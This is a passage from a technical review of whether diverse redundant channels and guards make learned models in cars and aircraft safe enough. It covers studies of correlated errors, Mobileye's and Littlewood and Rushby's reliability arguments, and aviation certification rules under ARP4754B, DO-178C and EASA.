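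Both studies are limited as evidence about safety. One used a single specification, and the other excluded problems that nearly all or almost none of the programs could solve, so its failure rates do not represent ordinary use. Developers have since released stronger models, which should make fewer mistakes, but these experiments give no reason to expect the remaining mistakes to be independent.

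### Trained image models

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) examined whether redundancy in perception systems could reduce the amount of labelled test data needed, as it would if the systems' failures were independent. They trained neural networks for the same image task and measured how often the networks' errors coincided.

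The errors remained correlated even when the networks had different architectures and were trained separately on separate data, and also when the loss rewarded independence. Giving the networks different views of the same object worked better. The researchers imitated different sensors with up to five flat projections of three-dimensional handwritten digits. The remaining correlation was still too high to reduce the amount of test data needed as much as independence would have. Handwritten digits are very different from road scenes, but the result supports the case for using different sensors rather than only different networks.

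Nagao and Machida tested object detectors on the same 2,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator, starting with one detector and adding others with different architectures. The table shows the share of objects that every detector got wrong, including false detections. It also shows the *mean average precision* after the detectors vote. This standard score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false detections.

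| Detectors | Every detector wrong | Score if any one detector is enough | Score if at least half must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 9.6% | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0.588 | 0.609 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.563 | 0.559 |

Each extra detector reduced the share of objects that all the detectors got wrong, but by less than it would have if their errors were independent. Based on the published figures, the error rates of the first two detectors add up to 37.1%. With independent errors, both would be wrong on at most 3.4% of objects, but both were wrong on 9.6%.

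After voting, only the four-detector system with the "at least half" rule clearly beat the best detector, RetinaNet, which scored 0.588 alone. Part of that advantage comes from the rule itself, which requires two detectors to agree out of four but three out of five. The fifth detector was also the weakest of the group, and adding it lowered the score under both rules.

The researchers then tried all 35 groups of three from a pool of seven detectors. Only one group, at 0.593, scored higher than RetinaNet. These scores treat all objects alike, so they don't show how many pedestrians in the car's path each system would have missed.

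Adding cameras instead of detectors gave worse results. With five cameras and one detector, the share of objects that the detector got wrong in every view fell from 19.4% to 9.7%, but the score with the "any one" rule also fell, from 0.522 to 0.387. The researchers scored every view against what the central camera could see, so the test is a better measure of how hard it is to match boxes between cameras than of whether a second view helps.

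Li and colleagues, who work for insurance companies, studied a related risk, that many models could fail at the same time. For example, if many hospitals buy models trained on the same public data, the models may all give the wrong dose in the same week. The researchers compared models of house prices, small images and short texts. Similar algorithms made similar errors, especially two methods that both combine many decision trees. Errors were correlated more widely among language models adapted to classify financial news than among the image models.

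Another test used eight models of house prices, each trained without one of the eight inputs. The errors of four of these models were strongly correlated. Their missing inputs, such as the number of rooms in the district, had little effect on the predictions, which depended mainly on location and income. Removing an input that a model barely uses therefore does little to make its errors differ from those of the other models.

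In the study's last comparison, models built on the same pretrained network tended to do well or badly together on different tasks. This shows that some pretrained networks are better than others. It does not show that two models would fail on the same input, because models that work on different tasks never receive the same input. The image models also had only 2,000 training images and 500 test images per data set, and the researchers did not try to make them accurate. The results are useful for choosing which models to compare, but far too coarse for estimating the rate of rare joint failures.

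### Training models to disagree more

Training models to disagree more is one way to try to reduce shared errors, which can limit the benefit of using several models. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested this on nearly 600 ensembles of neural networks in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023). Encouraging disagreement improved ensembles of small networks but made ensembles of large networks worse. Discouraging disagreement often did the large-network ensembles no harm.

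This makes sense because if five networks are each right on 99% of images, they make few errors that a different answer could correct. On nearly all the other images, a network can differ from the rest only by being less confident in the right answer or by giving a wrong one. Small networks make more mistakes, so the others have more to correct.

The researchers also looked at ways to add diversity without weakening the individual networks, such as mixing architectures. These still had a drawback, because choosing models for their diversity meant giving up better ones. Similarly, no group in the programming-contest study beat the best model.

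So more diversity does not always improve average accuracy, but it might still reduce dangerous failures. Suppose an ensemble makes 1,000 errors in a million inputs, including 80 dangerous errors shared by all its members. A more diverse ensemble that makes 1,200 errors, including only 20 dangerous ones shared by all its members, would look worse in these experiments but could be safer if the system stops whenever its members disagree. The ensemble studies cannot rule this out because they do not count dangerous errors shared by all members, but they do show that a diversity score should not be used by itself as evidence of safety.

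### Correlated errors among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four possible answers, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but large and accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

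Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites another study in which more capable models made more similar mistakes. He argues that this makes it risky to have one model write a program and a similar one check it. He also says nobody has yet directly measured whether models that write, defend and attack software fail together, so his argument remains a hypothesis for that whole process.

The programming-contest study seems to contradict this trend, because its stronger models had less in common with the others. Part of the difference may come from its measure of overlap, the *Z* score, which cannot get very high if one program fails much more often than the other. With ten tests, if two programs fail the same test and no others, *Z* is 3. If one program fails one test and the other fails five, *Z* is at most 1, even when the better program's only failure is shared. A strong model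 compared mostly with weak ones will therefore look more independent than it is.

These results don't apply directly to a braking system, which would not normally use a general language model, but they give less reason to expect that models will become more independent as developers improve them.

### Unusual conditions and manipulated inputs

Having several channels is most useful in conditions that make one of them fail, so it matters whether failures coincide more often in unusual conditions. In the programming-contest study, the share of program pairs with significantly correlated failures rose from 65.9% on ordinary inputs to 71.8% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and the average *Z* score rose from 2.04 to 3.39.

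Some of the rise in *Z* is due to the number of tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases on average, and *Z* grows with the square root of the number of tests. The larger number of tests would therefore raise *Z* from 2.04 to about 2.9 even if the overlap stayed the same. The remaining increase suggests that edge cases make programs fail together more often, though by less than the raw scores imply.

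For trained models, the unusual conditions are often ones that were missing from the training data. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues examined these in an earlier paper, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), and found that an ensemble's diversity gave it no special protection. Its performance on unfamiliar data depended strongly on its performance on familiar data, and a single larger network could do about as well.

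Manipulated inputs are a different problem because an attacker chooses them. The attacker can alter an image slightly so that a model misreads it, and the same image will often fool other models too. Ghanem lists this shared weakness among the consequences of building models from the same base or with the same architecture. Li and colleagues cite research in which diverse ensembles were harder to fool.

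Even if diversity makes an attack harder, a joint failure rate from ordinary testing is a poor measure of the risk from attackers. Suppose two models share 8% of their failures and fail together on 80 inputs in a million. Such inputs are rare in normal use, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time, so the risk depends on how hard they are to find. Using different sensors helps because a sticker that fools a camera may have no effect on radar.

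### Simulated driving and failures in service

In the experiments so far, researchers have counted wrong outputs, but whether a wrong output causes a collision depends on when it happens, how long it lasts and what the rest of the system does. For example, a pedestrian may be unharmed if a detector misses her for one frame but killed if it misses her for two seconds.

Wen and colleagues came closer to measuring this in 2025. They combined two or three models for reading traffic signs and damaged some of them to imitate memory errors and attacks. They then drove a simulated car in CARLA using several perception models, which they periodically reloaded from a clean copy. They conclude that this arrangement can improve correctness, and therefore safety, despite faults and attacks.

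This kind of damage is the easiest for a voting system to handle because it usually affects one model at a time, and the others can outvote the damaged one. Voting cannot correct a mistake that all the models learned in training.

The study's calculations allow for shared errors but simplify them. The formula for three models uses the overlap between pairs and assumes that, when the first model is wrong, the other two fail independently. In the earlier example of three obstacle detectors, each missed 100 obstacles, any two shared 20 misses and all three shared 10. The formula would give 4 misses shared by all three and 52 misses by a majority vote, but the correct numbers are 10 and 40. In this example, it overestimates the failures of a majority vote and underestimates those of a system that fails only when all three models do.

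Vitelli and colleagues reported the clearest reduction in simulated collisions, a 95% fall, which came from a rule-based layer around a single learned planner. No experiment described here shows a comparable fall from adding diverse models that were all undamaged.

Evidence from real operation is even scarcer. Knight and Leveson mention a survey of European systems that used redundant software, in which about half of the systems had faults common to more than one version. This confirms that shared faults also occur outside classrooms, but not how often they caused dangerous failures or how often a second version prevented one.

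These studies of learned models measure accuracy, shared errors on test data or behaviour in a simulator. None compares how often vehicles, aircraft or medical devices in service fail dangerously with and without a second, different model.

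## Arguing a failure rate for the combined system

Without failure records from service, engineers have to work out a two-channel system's failure rate from tests and analysis. The approach that takes the least effort is to test each channel separately and multiply the two rates. They can also test the complete system, or pair a complex channel with one simple enough that it may have no dangerous faults.

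### Multiplying the channels' rates

Mobileye makes the best-known case for multiplying failure rates. Many developers of automated cars merge data from cameras, radar and lidar into one model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) explains that the company instead builds two models, one from cameras and one from radar and lidar, and checks each against the RSS driving rules. Mobileye ran one fleet of development cars on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment.

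In an outline of its safety principles, Mobileye multiplies the two channels' chances of missing a critical object to get the chance that the combined system misses it. On this basis, Mobileye expects to need tens of thousands of hours of test data instead of millions. By the 3/*n* bound, for example, 30,000 hours without a failure put a channel's failure rate below 1 in 10,000 per hour. If two such channels fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours.

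The paper that introduced RSS, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), gives a more careful version of the argument. Its target is at most one accident in a billion hours for which the automated car is to blame. To show this directly, developers would have to record 3.3 million cars for a year. The paper instead proposes three subsystems with a majority vote, and it needs much less than full independence:

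- Only mistakes that affect safety count. A *safety-critical miss* means treating a dangerous situation as safe. A *safety-critical ghost* means treating a safe situation as dangerous, which could make the car brake hard at speed for no reason.
- Misses have to be roughly independent of other misses, and ghosts of other ghosts, but a miss in one subsystem may coincide with a ghost in another. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, for example, but the paper argues that it makes cameras miss objects and lidar report objects that are not there.
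- Two subsystems may make the same kind of mistake together up to *c* times as often as independent ones would, where *c* is a number that the engineers have to justify.

If each subsystem has a probability of at most *p* for a miss and at most *p* for a ghost, the vote goes wrong with probability at most 6*cp*², because there are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake. With *p* = 10⁻⁵ and *c* = 1, this bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The paper concludes that about 10⁵ examples are enough to test each subsystem, instead of 10⁹.

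*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) also argues that a sensing failure matters only if it prevents the car from complying with a safety model such as RSS. The rate of such failures is a better basis for a safety claim than average detection accuracy.

### How a small correlation removes the benefit

The saving depends on *c* staying small, which the 2017 paper supports by reasoning about the sensors, without measuring *c*. In the earlier example, each channel had a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and the correlation was 0.01. Both channels would then fail together with a probability of about 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or one in a million. The probability would be one in 100 million if the channels failed independently, so *c* is about 100. If developers improve both channels to 10⁻⁵ and the correlation stays the same, *c* rises to about 1,000.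 The three-subsystem vote would then go wrong with a probability of up to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 600 times the target.

Gottschalk and colleagues take one death per 250 million kilometres as a cautious figure for human drivers in Germany, or one every 2.5 to 5 million hours at average speeds of 50 to 100 km/h. If every joint failure killed someone, a system that failed once in 100 million hours would be 20 to 40 times as safe as human drivers, and one that failed once in a million hours would be 2.5 to 5 times as dangerous.

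Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated how many labelled images developers would need in order to show that a perception system is safe enough. The table uses their most favourable assumptions, including one image every 10 metres and a labelling cost of about €0.78 per image.

| Method | Labelled images | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test the whole system | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Test two channels separately, assuming independence | 52 million | €40 million |
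| Test two channels separately, assuming a correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |

In experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, the correlation between two networks' errors on handwritten letters was 0.71 when both trained on the same images and 0.58 when they trained on different ones. It was about 0.25 when each network received a different view of a three-dimensional digit. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, so the correlation between Mobileye's two channels may well be much lower.

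However, proving that the correlation is low takes a lot of data. In 10 million hours of driving with both channels running, independent channels with failure rates of 10⁻⁴ per hour would have a 10% chance of failing together at least once. With a correlation of 0.01, they would fail together about ten times. Ten million hours would therefore be enough to rule out a correlation of 0.01, but a claim of 10⁻⁸ per hour requires a correlation of about 10⁻⁴ or less. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving a correlation that low takes about as much data as testing the whole system, which multiplying the channels' failure rates was supposed to make unnecessary.

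The fog argument is also incomplete. Fog weakens a lidar's beam as well as reflecting it, so the lidar may miss the same distant pedestrian as the camera. According to the 2017 paper, a lidar in heavy fog will report so many dangers that the car will already be driving slowly. This doesn't help in fog thick enough to hide a pedestrian but too thin to produce many false reports.

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a production car with two channels rather than three. If the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, engineers can multiply the channels' rates of missed obstacles but not their rates of false detections. If it waits for both reports, the reverse is true. Both channels also use RSS, so if engineers overestimate how hard the car can brake, both will accept the same unsafe gap.

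### Testing the complete system

Engineers can avoid estimating correlation by running both channels and the voter on the same inputs and counting the system's failures. The 3/*n* bound then applies however much the channels' failures overlap, and the test also covers mistakes in the voter. The disadvantage is that demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour still takes the full 300 million failure-free hours.

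Separate fleets cannot provide this evidence, because the camera-only cars and the radar-lidar cars do not record the same scenes. Mobileye can also test its perception software offline on data from driver-assistance systems in customers' cars, which have covered billions of miles. This data could test the camera channel thoroughly, but only cars with both sets of sensors can record a joint failure. Joint failures are also difficult to find in the recordings. Software can pick out the scenes on which the channels disagree, so that people need to label only those, but it would overlook a scene in which both channels miss the same cyclist, because they agree.

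Levy and Perl propose a statistical method that needs no knowledge of a system's internals. It makes small random changes to an input, records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time, and fits a normal distribution to these scores. The tail of the fitted curve gives an estimated probability of error even if no error occurred in the sample. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the curve fits in the tail, where there are few or no samples, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution.

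To cover a whole category of inputs, the method averages the estimates for many of them and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a margin of error. Estimating the average to within 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence takes more than 100 million inputs. Ordinary testing can show that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ with 30,000 failure-free trials, so the method does not make very low failure rates easier to establish.

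### Pairing a complex channel with a possibly perfect one

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code had no faults, so the target was a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per demand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

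Littlewood and Rushby call a channel *perfect* if it will never fail dangerously, however long it operates. Assessors cannot be certain that a channel is perfect, so they estimate the probability that it is not. One way to understand this probability is as the share of versions with a dangerous fault among all those the same development process could have produced.

Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. The system fails only if both fail, which can happen only if B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

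P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

When both channels are fallible, their failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied, because a difficult input makes both more likely to fail. Here, A's failure rate can be multiplied by the probability that B has a dangerous fault, because the input does not affect whether B has one. Suppose that A fails on 1,000 of every million demands, all of them in severe weather, and that there is a 99% chance that B is perfect. The system never fails if B is perfect, and fails on at most 1,000 demands in a million if it is not. The average failure rate is therefore at most 10 in a million, and this bound would be the same if A's failures occurred in good weather.

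This average combines two very different possibilities. A particular plant will probably never have a joint failure, but there is a 1% chance that its second channel provides no protection when the first fails.

The bound is useful only if B has a real chance of being perfect. A second neural network that gets 99.99% of test images right is certainly imperfect, so its probability of imperfection is 1 and the bound is just A's failure probability. The network may still prevent many failures, but the bound does not reflect them. A guard that compares a measured speed with a limit, however, is simple enough for experts to specify completely and prove correct. Littlewood and Rushby consider imperfection probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for thoroughly analysed software. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends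 the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is so small that it makes no practical difference. Testing alone could not show that a neural network meets this standard either.

The same reasoning works for a monitor on a machine that runs continuously. If a learned controller breaks a safety rule once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is one undetected violation in a million hours.

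### When the same doubt affects both numbers

Nobody knows either probability exactly, and a single doubt can affect both. Suppose that assessors are 90% sure that the developers understood the requirements. If they did, the assessors estimate A's failure probability at 0.0005 and B's probability of imperfection at 0.005. If they did not, both estimates are 11 times as high. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the product is 3.25 × 10⁻⁵, more than three times the product of the averages, 10⁻⁵.

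Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* for problems common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. They assume that the system always fails if such a problem exists, so the bound becomes approximately

*C* + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, which raises the total in the first example to 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better development reduced the other two numbers to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay at about 10⁻⁵. British assessors often apply a similar limit, rejecting claims below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system.

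Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) use confidence levels instead, without assuming that the doubts are independent. If assessors are 95% confident that A's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This leaves up to a 15% chance that the claim is wrong, with no limit on how unreliable the system would be in that case.

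### Wrong rules, shared sensors and false alarms

A perfect guard always checks its rule correctly, but the rule itself may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, when a monitor on an Airbus A300 treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor, working as specified, triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby advise engineers to assess separately how reliably a rule identifies real danger, because this varies from one situation to another.

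If a monitor shares sensors with the channel it checks, their formula needs an extra term for failures of the shared parts. In the earlier driving example, the planner made 100 unsafe proposals in a million scenes, 60 of them because the perception system missed an object. If a guard uses the same perception system and has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 60 + 0.01 × 40 = 60.4 per million. Better proof that the guard is correct could lower this bound by at most 0.4 per million.

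Unnecessary interventions need a separate calculation. A protection system that checks its sensors ten times a second makes about three billion decisions in ten years, and in nearly all of them it should do nothing. A second channel that can act alone is another source of unnecessary shutdowns. Where these are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability that a monitor is imperfect in this respect should be only 10⁻⁶. They would accept about 10⁻³ if tests also showed that even an imperfect monitor would rarely intervene without reason.

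Preventing false alarms can also disable a guard when the crew needs it. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers could not send its commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms.

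### Adding prior evidence to a failure-free record

Littlewood and Strigini showed that a failure-free test record cannot by itself support a claim of reliability over a period much longer than the test. Bayesian methods can add other evidence, such as a proof or the developers' past results. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors could justify. In a *conservative* Bayesian calculation, assessors state only one or two beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else.

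Suppose that assessors believe with probability θ that a component has no dangerous faults, and want to show that its failure probability is at most *b*. The worst case is that a faulty component has a failure probability just above *b*, since this is the hardest to detect. After *n* failure-free demands, the remaining probability that the claim is wrong is at most

(1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

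The table shows how many failure-free demands reduce this to 5% for a claim of 10⁻⁴.

| Prior belief that the component has no dangerous faults | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| None used (3/*n* bound) | 30,000 |
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 80% | 15,600 |
| 90% | 7,500 |

A prior belief of 50% barely reduces the amount of testing needed, while a prior belief of 90% reduces it by three quarters. At 95%, the assessors would need no testing, because the claim would rest entirely on their prior belief.

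For a neural network, they could start instead from a belief that its failure probability is below 10⁻⁵. If they were 90% sure of this, they would need about 8,300 failure-free demands to support the claim of 10⁻⁴. Justifying the 90% is difficult. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for track records, eight earlier models that had all achieved 10⁻⁵ would be enough, if the new one was comparable. But testing each of those models to that level would have taken 300,000 failure-free demands.

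This method suits a simple guard better, because a proof can justify a strong prior belief. Littlewood and Rushby also cite work in which Littlewood and Povyakalo conclude that, as failure-free operation accumulates, assessors should increasingly believe that the software is perfect rather than that it has faults that rarely cause failures. The record has to include occasions when the guard was needed, because a guard that has never received an unsafe command may have run without failure even if it can't stop one.

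### Updates and changing conditions

Mobileye argues that separate channels make updates easier because developers can validate a change to one channel on a smaller data set. This is true only if the update does not make the channels' failures overlap more. Retraining one channel on the other's labels can increase that overlap. Testing the channels separately would not reveal the increase, and developers have to restart a joint test after every update to either channel.

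Littlewood and Rushby's argument makes updates easier to handle because it does not depend on the overlap. If developers retrain the complex channel every month and leave the guard unchanged, they need 3,000 failure-free demands to show again that the complex channel's failure probability is below 10⁻³, which takes about two days at one demand a minute. Multiplying that bound by a 1% chance that the guard is imperfect again gives 10⁻⁵, before any allowance for common problems. Testing the whole system to 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 demands, or about seven months, so each test would be out of date long before it ended.

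Developers still have to reassess the failures the guard cannot detect, because retraining can make them more common. With a conservative Bayesian claim, assessors can keep their belief in an unchanged guard, but they need new grounds for any belief about the retrained model and must restart its count of failure-free demands.

Conditions can also drift while the software stays the same, as when electric scooters become more common or a camera lens gets scratched. If both channels become ten times less reliable, the product of their failure rates rises a hundredfold, and new conditions that are hard for both also make their failures more correlated. Joint tests and failure-free hours from the old conditions no longer represent the system's use. A proof that a guard follows its rule remains valid, but the rule may depend on physical values that have changed. In the earlier RSS example, a guard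 set to accept a gap of 40 m would still accept it after worn brakes raised the safe gap to 59 m.

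## How aviation certification treats these measures

Before an aircraft can carry passengers, its maker must convince a certification authority that every system on board is safe enough. The authority accepts calculated failure rates for hardware, but nobody has a trusted way to calculate them for complex software, so the maker must instead show that it developed and checked the software rigorously enough. How much a guard, a built-in constraint or a second model helps with certification depends on how much rigour the rules require and when they allow two items to meet that requirement together.

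### How severity sets the assurance level

Engineers list the ways each function could fail and classify each *failure condition* by its worst effect. A blank altitude display may be classified as only major, because the pilots notice it and have a standby instrument. If the display shows both pilots the same wrong altitude, they could fly into the ground, so that condition is catastrophic.

European and American guidance for large aircraft sets a maximum average rate for each class. ARP4754B, the industry's guide to developing aircraft systems, assigns each class an assurance level. The last column of the table applies the 3/*n* bound to each rate.

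| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour | Level | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 10⁻⁷ | B | 30 million |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 300,000 |
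| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 10⁻³ | D | 3,000 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | E | None |

A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need one year to collect the evidence for a major failure condition, 100 years for a hazardous one and 10,000 years for a catastrophic one. A test record can therefore support a learned function at level C or D, but hardly at level A or B.

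DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets a list of objectives for each level, such as having tests that cover every requirement. Level A has 71 objectives, level B has 69, level C has 62 and level D has 26. The number that someone other than the developer must check falls faster, from 30 at level A to 18 at level B, 5 at level C and 2 at level D.

Some of these objectives mean little for a neural network. *Structural coverage*, for example, measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), a paper from three manufacturers, points out that every neuron takes some part in processing every input. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

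### When independent items can carry lower levels

ARP4754B and its companion guide on safety assessment, ARP4761A, let engineers assign lower development assurance levels to two separate items (pieces of software or hardware) if a failure condition can occur only when both contain an error.

| Failure condition | One item alone | A main item and a second one | Two equal items |
|---|---|---|---|
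| Catastrophic | A | A and C | B and B |
| Hazardous | B | B and D | C and C |

These levels are minimums. If an item could cause a more severe condition on its own, it must meet the level for that condition. For example, a backup that can command a steep dive has to meet the level for an unwanted dive. Engineers also can't reduce the level again by splitting one of two level B items into two level C parts.

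The Simplex architecture fits the combination of A and C, with the guard and fallback at level A and the learned controller at level C. This works only if the guard can catch every controller error that could lead to the catastrophe. In the earlier driving example, the planner and its guard shared a perception system, so both failed when it missed an object. In an aircraft, that perception system would need to be at level A.

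Using two equal items reduces the requirements on each only slightly. Each of two level B programs must meet 69 of the 71 level A objectives, so together they may well cost more than one level A program. The rule also does not use failure rates, so engineers who follow it avoid the mistake of multiplying two rates but do not learn how rarely the pair fails.

Independence can mean two things in these guides. *Functional independence* means that two functions have different requirements, so one wrong requirement cannot defeat both. For example, wheel brakes and reverse thrust both slow an aircraft on the runway but have different requirements. *Item development independence* means that people develop the items separately, which protects against shared coding mistakes and faulty tools.

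When two teams program wheel brakes from the same specification, their programs have item development independence but not functional independence. The programs can have lower levels, but the specification still has to meet the full level for the failure condition. Engineers must also support the claim of independence with the rigour that level demands, usually through a *common mode analysis*, a search for single errors that could affect both items.

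### Dissimilar versions under DO-178C

DO-178C covers N-version programming under the name *multiple-version dissimilar software*. Developers can make versions dissimilar by using different teams, programming languages, compilers or processors. The standard gives little credit for this, because there is usually no way to measure how dissimilar two versions are or how much protection that adds. Each version normally has to meet all the objectives for its level, and the dissimilarity counts as extra protection. Developers who want to check the versions less thoroughly have to show that they would still find errors in each one just as well.

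DO-178C acknowledges that comparing versions may also cause the system to lose a working function if the versions differ, even briefly, by more than the comparator allows.

These rules apply after the ones in ARP4754B. If engineers assign level B to each of two programs in a function whose failure would be catastrophic, DO-178C requires both programs to meet all 69 level B objectives.

The experiment with AI coding agents supports this caution, because using different languages did little to prevent shared failures. An applicant who judged the protection by the number of languages would have overestimated it.

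### What independence would mean for two models

ARP4754B and DO-178C are based on the assumption that written requirements determine what a program does. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that much of a learned model's intended behaviour comes from its training instead. Training data therefore serve partly as a requirement, and two models trained on the same data share that requirement. The table extends this comparison to a pair of networks that detect other aircraft.

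| What the models share | Closest equivalent in conventional software | Error that could reach both | Independence it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling instructions | Written requirements | Nobody labels gliders | Functional |
| Training recordings | Written requirements | No examples with low sun | Functional |
| Labels from one team or model | Written requirements | The labels omit distant aircraft | Functional |
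| Pretrained weights | A reused code library | A weak response to small objects | Item development |
| Training or conversion software | A compiler | A rounding fault | Item development |

If an authority accepted this comparison, two networks with different designs but the same labelled data would have at most item development independence. The data, like the shared brake specification, would need checks at the full level for the failure condition, even if each network could be assigned a lower level. This is an inference from rules for conventional software, and an applicant would need the authority's agreement.

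Developers could achieve better separation by labeling one network's recordings from the position broadcasts that many aircraft send and having people label the other's by eye. Labels from the broadcasts would omit a glider without a transmitter, and people would miss an aircraft too small to see in the image, but the two sets of labels would seldom have the same gaps.

In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists independence between data sets among its proposed requirements for training, validation and test data. This separation keeps a model's test data out of its training. Two models could each meet the requirement and still have learned from the same recordings.

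### EASA's position

EASA also uses "level" for how much authority an AI system has. At AI Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it can act under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no human intervention. The assurance level still depends on severity, so a system can have little authority and a high assurance level, or the reverse.

The agency has set out its position in three documents.

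| Document | Status | Scope | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) | Guidance | Machine learning at AI Levels 1 and 2 | No items at assurance level A or B, and supervised training before use only |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed specifications | AI in all areas of aviation | Limited criticality at first, and no learning in operation |
| Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft guidance | Adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and AI Level 3 | None in EASA's announcement |

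Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper refined *learning assurance*, an approach from 2020 that extends the usual checks on development to the data and the training. The paper sets objectives that applicants can use until binding rules exist. Bezzecchi and colleagues list several of these objectives, including a numerical bound on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA leaves the methods open, so each applicant has to propose its own tools and processes.

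Bezzecchi and colleagues report the ban on items at levels A and B, quoting EASA as saying that it will "initially" accept only applications without them. EASA still planned some limit on severity for NPA 2025-07, telling Halldale that the framework starts by limiting the criticality of AI systems. Its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) describes the new techniques and the move to AI Level 3, but does not mention assurance levels. The ban is therefore EASA's last reported position on levels A and B, and the agency always meant to revisit it.

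Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that EASA allows no reduction in assurance level merely because the machine-learning part sits inside a larger system. Suppose a network performs a function whose failure would be catastrophic, and a conventional level A guard protects that function. If engineers may first assign the network level C under the ordinary rules, it falls within EASA's limits. If the network must take the level of the whole function, it needs level A, and EASA would refuse it.

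Their wording supports either reading. They require the machine-learning part to meet "its assigned level" in full, which could be the level C that the ordinary rules assign. But they also bar developers from assuming a lower criticality for a part within a larger system, though this restriction applies to only one particular reason for a reduction. An applicant would need EASA's answer before designing the system around a guard.

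**Monitoring.** *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, describes it as essential to check that inputs resemble those the developers planned for, because performance guarantees depend on it. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA is exploring runtime monitors as one way to meet its objectives. NPA 2025-07 also covers monitoring across a fleet in service, which can show that a model is getting worse over months but cannot stop a dangerous output.

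EASA observed in Issue 02 that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, but it left these methods to later issues. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* defines knowledge-based AI as solving problems by inferring from a base of logic or knowledge. Hybrid AI combines this with machine learning.

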